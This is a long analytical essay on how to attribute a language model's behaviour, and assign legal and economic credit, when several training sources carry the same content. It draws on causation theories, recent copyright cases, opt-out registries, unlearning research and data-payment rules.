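The best-known replacement is the NESS test, short for *necessary element of a sufficient set*. The legal scholar Richard Wright named it in 1985, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without it.

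The set of A, D and the developer's training procedure is enough for the model to learn the accusation, but without A it would not be. A is therefore a cause, and so are B and C. D is not a cause, because any set that is enough with D is also enough without it. If adding data never removes the behaviour, a source passes the test exactly when adding it to at least one selection of the other sources makes the behaviour appear. That is also the condition for a Shapley value above zero, when the utility is 1 if the model shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't.

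The order of training complicates this. Suppose the model was trained on A first and learned the accusation completely, so that B and C changed nothing later. Wright would say that A pre-empted B and C, which could have caused the outcome but didn't. That is a fair description of the training run, but it would make responsibility depend on how a program shuffled the documents. Such cases are probably rare, since second and third versions of a text often still help a model learn it.

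The NESS test also gives only a yes or a no, so one of a hundred sources with the same content passes just as a sole source does.

### Actual causation and degrees of responsibility

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define causation with equations. Let A, B and C equal 1 if the source is in the training data and 0 if it isn't, and let F equal 1 if the model states the fact. Then

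F = max(A, B, C).

In their 2005 version, A is an *actual cause* of F if there is some change to the other variables after which F depends on A. The change must leave F the same while A keeps its actual value. Setting B and C to 0 is such a change, because F stays at 1 with A present and drops to 0 without it. No change to the other variables would make F depend on D.

Hana Chockler and Halpern turned this into a *degree of responsibility*:

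responsibility = 1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that have to change before the outcome depends on the source. For the shared fact, A has k = 2 because both B and C must go first, so A, B and C each have a responsibility of 1/3. D has a responsibility of 1 for its own fact, where k = 0, and none for the shared one. In 2015 Halpern revised the definition of causation so that A, B and C together are the cause and each is only part of it, but the degree of responsibility is still 1/3.

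The degree of responsibility also distinguishes between cases that the Shapley value treats alike. In each of the following cases, the shared content is worth 60 points in total.

| Source | Other removals needed first | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of three sources, any of which is enough | 2 | 1/3 | 20 |
| One of three sources, any two of which are enough | 1 | 1/2 | 20 |
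| One of three sources, all of which are needed | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| One of a hundred sources, any of which is enough | 99 | 1/100 | 0.6 |

The degrees measure how close each source came to being decisive. They are not shares, because they add up to 1 in the first row but to 3 in the third.

These fractions are a poor limit on liability. If a developer collected ten more copies of the accusation, A's responsibility would drop from 1/3 to 1/13, although A's publisher had done the same thing. The law doesn't have to reduce the publisher's liability accordingly. In many legal systems, a victim can recover the whole loss from any one of several wrongdoers, who can then seek contributions from the others.

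Chockler and Halpern define *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected given what they knew when they acted. If A's publisher saw a 50% chance that nobody else would print the accusation and a 50% chance that two others would, its blame is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1/3 = 2/3. So a publisher who believed it had an exclusive story is more to blame than one repeating what everyone had already printed, even if their articles had identical effects on the model.

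### An output that no single removal changes

Dai and Gifford apply a version of the but-for test to generated images. They call an image unattributable if removing any one work, or any one artist's works, from the training data leaves the image almost unchanged. In US copyright law, a claimant without direct evidence of copying usually has to show that the defendant had access to the work, meaning a reasonable opportunity to see it, and that the two works are similar enough to suggest copying. Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", and that a developer could therefore get around copyright protection by collecting works on a large enough scale.

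The paper's wording is closer to a warning than a defence, but in MIT's account of the work, Gifford suggests that the outputs may be new creations rather than derivatives, and that companies should revise their models so they can prove it. The paper's method for doing this is to generate images until one has a small enough counterfactual radius, which is the largest change that any single removal causes.

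Yavuz (2026), in *‘Attribution decay’ complicates the picture of AI-generated images, scientists find*, asks what this would mean for David Hockney's painting *A Bigger Splash*. Dai replies that a model trained without any of Hockney's works might still produce something like the painting if the data contained traces of it. Yavuz suggests such traces could include parodies and glimpses of the painting in other pictures. A company could then argue in court that the original played no part.

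### Replies to the argument

The inference about access fails because testing what happens without a work means removing it from the training data, so the work must have been there. A developer who presents the test as evidence therefore concedes the opportunity that access requires. A small radius would be more relevant to independent creation, the defence that someone arrived at a similar work without copying, but it helps only if no other unit carries the same expression.

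In the Hockney case, other units would also carry the painting's content. A photograph of the painting on a museum wall reproduces it, and a close parody may too. Under US law, someone who copies a copy can infringe the original without having seen it. Removing Hockney's own files but keeping the photographs is like removing A but keeping B and C.

Semafor's *Gen AI outputs are unattributable, study finds* (2026) gives a weaker example, in which a model trained without any Picassos still produces something that resembles one. Copyright would not normally cover a resemblance in style alone, whatever the training data contained. The result would matter much more if the output closely matched a particular painting.

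As the example of A, B and C shows, a source that wasn't needed may still have contributed. Dai partly concedes this to Yavuz when he says that the model wouldn't exist if every artist withdrew. The developer is also a single actor who chose to copy all the works, so a court asking what would have happened without the developer's conduct could reasonably suppose that none of the copying at issue took place, rather than removing one picture at a time.

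Training involves copying whether or not the model produces a similar output. Yavuz points out that a company could show that an output was unattributable and still be liable for how it trained the model. Dai himself finds it ironic that, if training is infringement, "the more infringement you do, the less infringing the output is."

James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, draws a more careful conclusion in MIT's account. If attribution worked, it would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. But the study gives reason to think attribution will fail for the models people care about, he says, so technologists and courts will need other ways to assess copying. A court in Munich had already used a different way to assess it.

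### Memorised songs in Munich

GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025) is the regional court's judgment. Both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what a named song's lyrics were, with online search switched off in the custom agents they used. The answers contained changes, but the lyrics were clearly recognisable.

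The court compared the answers with the originals and concluded that the lyrics were too long and complex to match by chance, citing an article Grimmelmann co-wrote. OpenAI argued that users can provoke such outputs, and gave an example in which thirteen riddles, each with a one-word answer, produced lines from two of the songs. The court thought this example supported GEMA, because GEMA's questions had produced the lyrics without such steering.

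The court held that the models themselves contained copies of the lyrics. It rejected the argument that GEMA had to identify a distinct piece of data for each song and compared the model to an image file that spreads the information about a picture throughout the file. GEMA therefore did not have to show which parameters held a song's lyrics or which website had supplied them.

The repetition of the lyrics online helped GEMA's case. The court noted that a model may reproduce a text because it appeared on many websites, and that researchers suspect repetition is a main cause of memorisation. A leave-one-out test would therefore probably not have singled out one page as the source of the lyrics, but the judges did not need to identify one, because every page contained the same protected words.

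Commentators disagree about what the judgment means for training in general. EU law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI*, reads the court as applying the exception to the preparation of training data but not to training itself. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the court as applying it to training too, as long as the model doesn't memorise the works. On that second reading, whether it was lawful to train on a song could depend on how often the song appears in the data, because a model might memorise a song that appears on a thousand sites but not one that appears once. The case has gone to a higher court in Munich.

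The same court ruled against the music generator Suno on 31 July 2026 (LG München I, 2026). It prohibited copying six musical works for training, storing them in the model, offering the model to the public and producing altered versions as outputs. These are separate orders, so a defence against the order on outputs would not necessarily work against the order on copying for training. Suno had obtained the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier to downloading. The training took place in the United States, and Conventus Law reports that the court applied US copyright law to it and rejected fair use, the US doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

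GEMA's evidence in the Suno case also shows a weakness of comparing outputs. Its staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, a title and a musical style, and repeated the same prompt 176 times for one song and four times for another. GEMA says it then chose the outputs that showed the infringement most strikingly. A close match on a long melody can still be convincing, but a court should know the number of attempts because it affects how surprising the match is.

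### Training copies in London, Luxembourg and the United States

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the English High Court reached a different result about an image generator. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*, Getty accepted by the time of the trial that it had no evidence of training in the United Kingdom, and dropped its claim about training there. The main remaining copyright question was whether the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had imported or dealt in. Gizmodo's *OpenAI's Smackdown by a German Court Hints at What's Next for AI* quotes the judge as saying that a model which has never stored or reproduced any copyright works is not an infringing copy.

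The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. The Munich judges found that specific lyrics could be recovered from the model, while the English judge worked from the premise that the model stored no works. The English ruling is not settled either, because the judge in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* gave Getty permission to appeal on the grounds that the point was novel and important.

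In *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher also made a training claim that lacked evidence, alleging that Google had used its news articles to train Gemini and had reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the EU's Court of Justice in November to treat the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on the articles. An Advocate General's opinion is independent and does not bind the judges, who have yet to rule.

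Szpunar also addressed training, in case the judges want guidance on it. He thinks the text and data mining exception generally allows it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). He proposed that the chatbot's answers could infringe in some circumstances. This would depend on whether Google had got around a barrier such as a paywall, and on whether an answer merely relates the facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original.

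This distinction would remove many disputes over redundancy. If newspapers A, B and C reported the same verdict, the press publishers' right would let each claim only for its own wording, not for the fact, however much the fact improves the model. The chatbot in the case also fetches articles from the web while answering, so Google could in principle log which page it used instead of inferring this from the model's parameters.

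A model may be trained on an article in one country and use it to answer a question in another country months later. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input/output dichotomy in AI copyright* discusses whether the law should treat training and output as a single act. Szpunar compares them to unlawfully copying a book in one country and distributing it in another. The post criticises this comparison because training produces a model, which it regards as a different product that contains no copies as such. The Munich court would say that the model does contain copies of the nine songs.

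US courts have paid more attention to how developers obtained works and to the market for them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a federal judge held in June 2025 that training on the authors' books was fair use, and so was scanning print copies that Anthropic had bought. He did not excuse the pirated copies that the company had downloaded for a permanent library. Acquisition records can distinguish the purchased and pirated versions of a book, but no attribution score could do so if both versions have exactly the same words and the same effect on a model.

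In *Kadrey v. Meta*, another case from 2025, authors sued over the use of their books. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the court did not consider whether a model's parameters are themselves copies. The court treated harm to the market for the books as the most important factor and found that the authors had not proved such harm. US courts assessing this factor can ask what would happen if the defendant's conduct became widespread. This question concerns a group effect, so a developer cannot answer it by showing that leaving out one book would have made no difference.

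### Which questions depend on attribution

Most of the disputes in these cases do not depend on tracing an output to a single source.

| Question | Main evidence | Is it necessary to attribute an output to one source? |
|---|---|---|
| Did the developer copy the work for training? | Training records or planted markers | No |
| Did the developer obtain its copy lawfully? | Download logs, receipts and licences | No |
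| Does the model contain the work? | Long matches in response to simple prompts | No, because any copy of the work will do |
| Does an output infringe the work? | Similarity, access and evidence of independent creation | Sometimes, to help exclude independent creation |
| How much of the model's value came from the work? | Group removal and a rule for dividing credit | No, but it is necessary to estimate contributions |

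Dai and Gifford's result is relevant mainly to the fourth row. The training claims in *Getty* and *Like Company* met difficulties at a much earlier stage, because the claimants could not show where training had happened or whether their articles had been part of it.

### California's AB 412

California's Assembly Bill 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, aimed to provide some of that evidence. It would require developers to document the copyrighted works they used to train generative models and to tell copyright owners who asked whether their works were included. The argument for the bill is that creators cannot license their work or enforce their rights in it if only the developer knows whether a model was trained on it.

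The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill. It argued that small developers would find it practically impossible to track the copyright status of everything in a large dataset. In its view, only large companies could afford the lawyers and staff to do this, so the bill would strengthen the companies that already dominate the field.

The EFF is right that compiling a complete list would be hard. A web page rarely has a copyright registration number, and a song may appear on hundreds of pages under the wrong title or with a line missing. The duty to answer requests is more practical than a duty to compile a full list, because searching for a work that its owner has submitted is much easier than identifying the owner of every document. The search would still miss some paraphrases and altered copies, and a developer that had discarded its data might have nothing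 to search.

A list would also answer only the question of inclusion, not who wrote a text first or how much the model depended on it.

### Planted markers

A publisher without access to the training records can sometimes create its own evidence that a model was trained on its text. Before publishing, it generates 100 random strings of the same form, picks one at random to include in the text and keeps the other 99 secret. It later checks the probability the model assigns to each string. If the model was not trained on the published string, that string has only a one in a hundred chance of ranking first. Using several independent strings in this way makes an accidental result much less likely.

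A marker makes part of a redundant text unique. B and C may carry the same fact as A, but they don't contain A's random string unless someone copied it from A. A model that recognises the string has almost certainly been trained on A's text or a copy of it. This does not show that the model needed A to learn the fact.

A negative result proves little, because the string may have appeared too few times in training for the model to memorise it, or a filter may have removed it as nonsense. The test also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

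### Tracing a harmful behaviour

Suppose a model recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, and thirty documents contain the error. Ranking the documents by influence score will put one at the top, perhaps because it uses the same words as the question. Blaming its author would be arbitrary, since each of the other 29 may have been just as capable of causing the mistake, and deleting the document would leave those 29 in the training data. Developers have better evidence than outsiders because they can change the data and train again.

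The NESS test suggests a better procedure.

1. Search for every document that contains the error, including paraphrases.
2. Replace them all with unrelated text, retrain the model and check whether the error is gone.
3. If it is gone, put back one document at a time, training a separate model for each.
4. If no document brings the error back alone, put them back in pairs or larger groups.

If restoring one document on its own brings the error back, that document was sufficient in that setting. With A, B and C, the first retrained model, which has none of the three, would have a utility of 40, and restoring any one of them would raise it to 100. For thirty documents, the first three steps take 31 retrained models, or several times that to average out random variation. Retraining a large model that many times may cost too much, and a smaller model used instead may respond differently to paraphrases.

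If the error remains after the second step, the developer has missed some of the documents or the model has learned the error in another way. In either case, it would be premature to attribute the remaining error to the thirty documents, although they may have helped cause it.

The developer can fix the model without finding out who is responsible, by removing the whole group of sources or training the model on corrections, then testing it with new questions. Responsibility matters when the developer decides what to do about the sources. If 29 sites copied the dose from one careless manual, the developer may want to stop using the manual and warn its publisher. If 30 writers made the same mistake independently, excluding any one of them would do little to prevent a repeat.

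## What refusing consent achieves when the same content is available elsewhere

A writer's refusal to let a developer train on their work may change little about the model if other websites carry the same content. Even if the developer complies fully, the model may behave as if the writer had agreed. Similarly, when thirty documents contain the same wrong dose, excluding one of them does little to correct the model.

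Suppose A is a local newspaper that refuses. A news aggregator carries a full copy of its article, a forum page quotes four paragraphs, and B and C have reported the same fact in their own words. Whether the refusal works depends on what A wants. It could want any of these outcomes:

- The developer doesn't use the copy on A's own website.
- The developer doesn't use the article at all, whichever site it comes from.
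- The model doesn't reproduce the article's wording.
- The model doesn't know the fact that the article reported.

Leaving the article out of the training data doesn't guarantee that the model can't reproduce it. A developer could also train on the article and then block the model from quoting it, which would protect the wording, but the developer would still be using the article without consent.

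### Opt-outs tied to a location or to a work

EU copyright law lets owners exclude their works from commercial text and data mining by reserving their rights. Many do this with robots.txt, a text file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not fetch. The file covers only one site, so when an aggregator carries a copy of a work, only the aggregator's owner can use robots.txt to ask crawlers not to fetch that copy. A writer who publishes on someone else's platform usually has no control over the platform's file.

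Robots.txt also depends on crawlers to obey it. Creative Commons, the non-profit behind the best-known open licences, complains in *Key Issues* (2026), a submission to the European Commission, that there is no agreed standard for opting out and that existing tools such as robots.txt are not respected. Wührl and colleagues list ignoring robots.txt among the ways AI companies have obtained material without its creators' consent.

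The alternative is to attach the refusal to the work. The owner enters the work in a registry with a fingerprint, a short code that a program computes from the content. A developer then computes fingerprints for the documents it has collected and checks them against the registry. Some fingerprints stay similar when the content changes slightly, so the developer can find the aggregator's copy even if the aggregator has altered the headline. The method has the same weaknesses as any search for near-duplicates, and would probably miss the quoted paragraphs on the forum page.

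| What A wants | Robots.txt on A's site | Registry that the developer checks |
|---|---|---|
| No use of A's own copy | Yes, if crawlers obey it | Yes |
| No use of the article in any copy | No, because the aggregator's copy remains | Mostly, although quotations and heavily altered copies may remain |
| No reproduction of the wording | Not reliably | More likely, but not certain |
| No knowledge of the fact | No | No, because B and C report it |

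The registry column describes a system that does not yet exist on the necessary scale. Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, write that Europe still has no reliable way for an opt-out to reach AI companies, or for those companies to find the opt-outs they must respect. They propose a network of certified registries, based on 18 months of running the CommonsDB pilot. The pilot registered public domain works, which anyone may use, so it tested the technical system more than refusals. McCarthy (2026), in *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*, reports that the CommonsDB consortium presented the results in September to an audience that included model developers and officials.

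Creative Commons wants an EU registry of opt-outs. Wham (2026), writing in *Copyright & AI* for a technology industry association, objects to the Commission mandating "flawed opt-outs", a phrase from the article's title, and prefers international standards. Biga (2026), in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, also concludes that opt-outs need standardised, machine-readable reservations. The two sides therefore agree that a standard is needed but disagree about who should set it. The Commission's consultation on the subject closed on 3 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026).

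Refusing training also doesn't stop a chatbot from fetching the article while it answers a question, so a publisher that objects to this retrieval has to refuse it too. In *Like Company*, Szpunar classes retrieval, but not training, as an online use of a press publication.

### Removing texts that a model could complete

Even a perfect registry might not stop a model from producing the wording. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by deleting texts and retraining from scratch.

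The researchers first trained language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They took the first 50 tokens of every training document, gave the model 25 of them and checked whether it produced the other 25 exactly. The model with 1.6 billion parameters reproduced 151,598 sequences this way. They then removed those sequences from the training data and trained a new model of the same size on the rest.

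With a filter that removed only exact copies of the 50-token sequences, the new models could still complete up to about 40% of the deleted sequences word for word. The strictest filter the researchers tried deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five or more consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, and the models could still complete about 1% of them. The exact filter had removed 0.05% of the training tokens, while the five-token filter removed 31%, most of which must have been unrelated text that happened to share a common phrase. Removing that much text to honour opt-outs would be impractical for any developer.

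Near-duplicates explain most of the completions that remained after exact filtering. One deleted sequence came from a genealogy site's page about the surname Newland. The site uses the same sentences for every family, so a model can learn them from other pages and copy the name from the prompt. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a few randomly chosen sequences and found near-duplicates of every one.

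The sequences that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. Models trained on other data could often complete these too, so the explanation is general knowledge rather than a copy the filter missed. The researchers found no case of a model composing an original passage that happened to match a deleted one.

Liu and colleagues' 40% figure comes from sequences that a model had already memorised, which are unusually likely to have many copies. The sequences were also short, and many were boilerplate. The figure therefore doesn't measure the chance that a model will recite an article whose owner has refused consent. A distinctive page of a novel that appears on only one site would be much harder for a model to complete after the page was removed from its training data.

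In a second experiment, the researchers tried to make a model recite a text without ever showing it an intact copy. They chose recent passages of about 1,000 characters, made up to 2,000 altered versions of each, and fine-tuned existing models on those versions. When they replaced about half the tokens in each version at random, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to complete one of the original passages verbatim. They replaced different tokens in each version, so together the versions contained the whole text. This is an extreme case of what Shilov and colleagues found for inexact duplicates. A developer could therefore truthfully report that no long run of words from A's article remains in the data, even though the model can still recite the article.

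### What follows for unlearning requests

Machine unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as though it had never been trained on certain data. Researchers usually treat a model retrained from scratch without that data as the ideal result. Liu and colleagues point out that their experiment produced exactly such a model, and that it still sometimes produced the output.

In the four-source example, perfect unlearning of A would leave the model's behaviour unchanged, so A's owner could not tell from the model's answers whether the developer had done anything. Even if the model stopped stating the fact, the developer might simply have added an output filter and kept the article in the training data. Only training records can prove that the developer stopped using the article.

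An unlearning request should therefore specify the outcome the person wants. If they object to the use of a work, the developer needs to search for its copies and remove them from future training runs. A filter that compares the model's answers with the protected text may better serve someone who objects to the model reciting it, since the filter works whichever copy the model learned from. Liu and colleagues make the related suggestion that a unit of data could be a group of similar sequences instead of a single one.

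To stop the model from giving the fact at all, the developer would have to remove B's and C's reports too, or train the model not to answer questions about it. Either would affect other people, including B and C, who may have agreed to the use of their work so that readers would learn the fact. Someone whose home address has leaked onto thirty websites has a much stronger case for asking this than a newspaper that was one of three to report a court verdict. The person's request would have to cover the address wherever it appears.

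### When other people's data reveal yours

Economists have studied a similar problem with personal data. A data externality is an effect that one person's decision to share data has on someone else. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) models a platform that buys data to estimate something about each of its users, such as their preferences. If two users are similar, the platform also learns about one when it buys the other's data.

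Suppose a platform is estimating one value for each of two users, you and a neighbour. Before it has any data, each estimate has a variance of 1. Each person's data show their true value plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. *Leaked information* is the amount by which the data reduce the platform's average squared error. If ρ is the correlation between your true value and your neighbour's, the leaked information about you is ρ²/2 if only your neighbour shares, 1/2 if only you share and 2/(4 − ρ²) if you both do.

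| Who shares | Leaked about you, no correlation | Leaked about you, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only your neighbour | 0 | 0.405 |
| Only you | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Both | 0.500 | 0.627 |

If your neighbour shares their data and it is uncorrelated with yours, refusing to share your own protects 0.5 units of information. If the correlation is 0.9, refusing protects only 0.222 units, because the platform has already learned 0.405 units about you from your neighbour's data. The lowest price you would accept for your data falls in the same proportion, since it compensates you only for the additional information your own sharing reveals.

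The low price can lead to sales that leave both users worse off. Suppose each user values a unit of privacy at 2, while a unit of information is worth 1 to the platform. If the users' data were uncorrelated, the platform would gain 0.5 from each user's data but would have to pay 1 for it, so it wouldn't buy. With a correlation of 0.9, it can pay each user 0.444, or 0.888 in total, for information worth 1.254. Each user loses privacy worth 1.254 in return for 0.444.

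You would both do better by refusing, and at that price refusing is also a stable outcome. If you expected your neighbour to refuse, you would refuse too, because you would lose privacy worth 1 by selling alone. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the platform can steer users towards the outcome it prefers when more than one is stable. In their model, competition between platforms doesn't solve the problem, and closing the data market sometimes raises total welfare. They also propose an intermediary that would transform each person's data to remove the part that reveals information about others.

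Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, show what happens to the price as the number of people grows. In their model, an intermediary buys data from N consumers and sells them to a producer, who uses them to set prices. Each consumer receives

m = (3/8) × [G(S) − G(S without i)],

where G is the fraction of the variation in a consumer's willingness to pay that the data explain. The part in brackets is the leave-one-out effect of consumer i's data on G.

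Suppose every consumer has the same true willingness to pay, and each consumer's data measure it with independent noise of equal variance. If the values are normally distributed, G is N/(N + 1), which gives the following payments.

| Consumers | Payment to each | Payments to all consumers | Producer's payment to the intermediary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.125 | 0.333 |
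| 100 | 0.00004 | 0.0037 | 24.8 |

A single consumer would require more for their data than the producer will pay. When there are a hundred consumers, the producer pays almost 200 times as much as it would for one consumer's data, and the consumers together receive about a fiftieth of what the single consumer would require.

Other people's data can also help you. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, consumers share a bias in judging a medical treatment, and pooling their data lets each correct for it. Sun (2026), in *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data*, finds that whether disclosing other people's data helps or harms a person depends on the price that person would otherwise face. When a firm discloses one customer's record, similar customers who would have been offered a low price may lose it, while others may gain a discount.

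In Sun's model, the best policy lets each customer veto the use of someone else's record in setting that customer's price. This does better than a ban on disclosure or no regulation. The veto covers an inference about a person no matter who supplied the data. An ordinary opt-out protects little when the data are correlated because it applies only to what the person supplied.

These models concern personal data rather than articles used to train a language model, and A has no privacy to lose in a fact it has published. But A faces the same bargaining problem as the individuals in the models. If B and C have agreed to let the developer use their reports, the developer loses nothing when A refuses, so it has no commercial reason to offer A anything.

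### Withholding together

A developer can ignore a refusal from A, B or C alone, but together they can withhold 60 points of utility. *Data Strikes*, by Vincent, Hecht and Sen, examines collective refusal as a way for the public to pressure technology companies by depriving their models of training data. Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike* reports an estimate from the research that about 30% of Netflix's users, some 55 million people, would have to delete their data to wreck its recommendations. *Data Leverage* (2020) adds that the effect depends on which data go missing, so organisers might recruit the heaviest users first.

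Who joins a strike matters even more when several sources carry the same content. If a random 30% of sources joined, a fact that only one source carried would have a 30% chance of disappearing from the training data. For a fact that three sources carried, the chance would be 0.3³, or 2.7%, and for ten sources it would be less than one in 100,000. A small strike by every source that carries the same content can therefore achieve more than a much larger strike by sources chosen at random. Organising the small strike requires the same search for shared content that attribution does.

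Another tactic is to give data to a competitor, which Vincent and Hecht call conscious data contribution in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”*. This needs less coordination than withholding data, because A can give the shared fact to a rival that has none of the three reports without anyone else's help, but cannot take it away from a developer that has B's report.

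In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers and artists negotiate through organisations that represent them, over permitted uses and reporting as well as money. Some evidence suggests that organised groups get better terms. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (2025) counts 24 major data deals, only seven of which pay the people who created the data. One exception is *Le Monde*, whose journalists secured a quarter of the revenue through their union.

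The main difficulty is keeping the group together. Suppose A, B and C agree to charge 60 for their shared fact and take 20 each. If C secretly offers it for 30, C earns 10 more and the developer saves 30. A and B get nothing, so they have a reason to undercut C, and the price falls towards zero. Larger groups also face free riding, which *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) traces to the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. If a strike wins better terms for everyone, people who never joined it benefit too. In MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021), the researcher Ali Alkhatib says it is hard to build a lasting community out of people who may use a search engine for five seconds.

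Competition law is another obstacle. An agreement among rival publishers to withhold their work until a buyer meets a common price looks much like a cartel. Vincent and colleagues ask regulators to clarify the rules or create a safe harbour for such groups, and argue that without them the value of information will go to a few companies with enormous bargaining power. The worry about cartels is still reasonable, because a group that controls every copy of something can charge up to its full value, which a large developer might be able to pay but a small one might not.

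The group also can't control substitutes. If a public-domain document contains the same fact, the group effect of A, B and C drops from 60 to zero. Even without such a document, copyright doesn't protect facts, so the developer could pay someone to establish the fact again and write it up. If that costs 5, the group can't charge much more than 5. Vincent and colleagues advise producers to license their work in ways that prevent "backdoor access" through other channels, but this works better for a music catalogue or a steady supply of new reporting than for a fact that is already public. Collective refusal therefore works best for content that nobody else can cheaply reproduce.

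### Refusal as a right

Many people who refuse consent would reject the standard used so far, that refusal succeeds only if it changes the model or the price. A novelist may simply not want to contribute to a product they object to, just as a pacifist may refuse a job at an arms factory that could easily hire someone else. Acemoglu and colleagues cite two older accounts of privacy that fit this view, Warren and Brandeis's right to be let alone and Westin's idea of control over one's personal information. Neither account makes the right depend on how much an outsider could learn from somebody else.

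Wührl and colleagues say creators protest because developers don't disclose whose work they use, which prevents creators from exercising their rights, including moral rights such as being named as the author. A creator who doesn't know that a developer has used their work cannot object to that use, whatever effect the work had on the model.

Letting a developer ignore any refusal that would make no difference on its own also creates a problem. The developer could tell A that its refusal is pointless because B and C have the same content, then say the same to B and to C. It would use all three against their wishes, although together they could have withheld 60 points. This is the same mistake as concluding that no source is responsible because no single source was necessary.

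If A's article adds nothing to the model because the same content is available elsewhere, leaving it out does not reduce performance, so the developer has less excuse for using it without consent. The developer would still have to find the article and its copies. That work may be considerable for a small developer, and it is the best argument for a shared registry.

Biga instead asks whether stronger control for creators is worth the economic benefits society would give up. The brief notes that copyright still applies to what a model generates, even where the law allows unrestricted training. That protects A if a chatbot recites A's article, but it doesn't help a writer who objects to being part of the training.

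The right to refuse consent also has limits. A can object if the developer trains on any copy of its article, including the aggregator's, even if leaving the article out would have produced an identical model. A has no such objection if the developer leaves out every copy and the model learns the fact from B, which covered the same hearing and agreed to the use of its report.

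## Paying sources when their contributions overlap

A newspaper that lets a developer train on its articles will usually want payment. If newspapers A, B and C all carry the same fact, the developer could pay all three for it, just one, or none.

### Five ways to divide 100

Suppose the developer sets aside 100 for the four sources, one unit of money for each point of utility.

| Rule | A | B | C | D | Unpaid | What earns money |
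|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | Content that nobody else supplies |
| Shapley | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 | Useful content, however many others have it |
| Banzhaf, rescaled | 17.6 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 47.1 | 0 | Useful content, with a bonus if it is unique |
| Originals first, if B and C copied A | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | Useful content that the source did not copy |
| Flat fee | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 0 | Being on the list of sources |

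Leave-one-out is the cheapest rule for the developer, and it also gives the developer a reason to collect copies. If one more page with D's fact is added to the training data, D's payment drops from 40 to 0 and the developer owes nobody anything. *Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how this could happen even if the developer doesn't set out to collect copies. As a body of works grows, a model can reach the same output in more ways, until no single work is essential, except in fields where highly original works keep appearing. In most fields, a rule that pays only for essential works would therefore pay less and less as the training data grew.

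Paying originals first depends on knowing who copied whom. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* offers a compromise when the evidence is incomplete. Where records prove that one dataset derives from another, the method excludes every ordering that puts the copy before the original. Where they don't, it uses weights to make some orderings more likely than others. If the weights put A ahead of B and C in 60% of the orderings, and put B and C each ahead of the other two in 20%, A would get 36 and B and C would get 12 each. Someone still has to choose the weights, and A and B would probably disagree about them.

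### Whether copying pays better than reporting

The rules also affect what people publish. Suppose a fifth source, E, can copy A's fact, copy D's fact, or report a new fact that adds 20 points. The budget stays at 100 if E copies and grows to 120 if E reports something new. For the originals-first rule, assume the records show any copying by E.

| Rule | E copies A | E copies D | E reports a new fact |
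|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Shapley | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Banzhaf, rescaled | 10.7 | 23.5 | 22.9 |
| Originals first | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Flat fee | 20 | 20 | 24 |

If the new fact costs 10 to report and copying costs nothing, E does better by copying D under the Shapley value, the rescaled Banzhaf value and the flat fee. The rescaled Banzhaf value is meant to favour unique content, but here that makes D's fact the most profitable to copy. Zheng and colleagues note more generally that paying originals and duplicates equally may weaken the incentive to supply original data.

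Leave-one-out gives E no reason to copy, but it doesn't protect D if E copies anyway. Only the originals-first rule both rewards E for reporting and leaves D's income unchanged, if the records are right.

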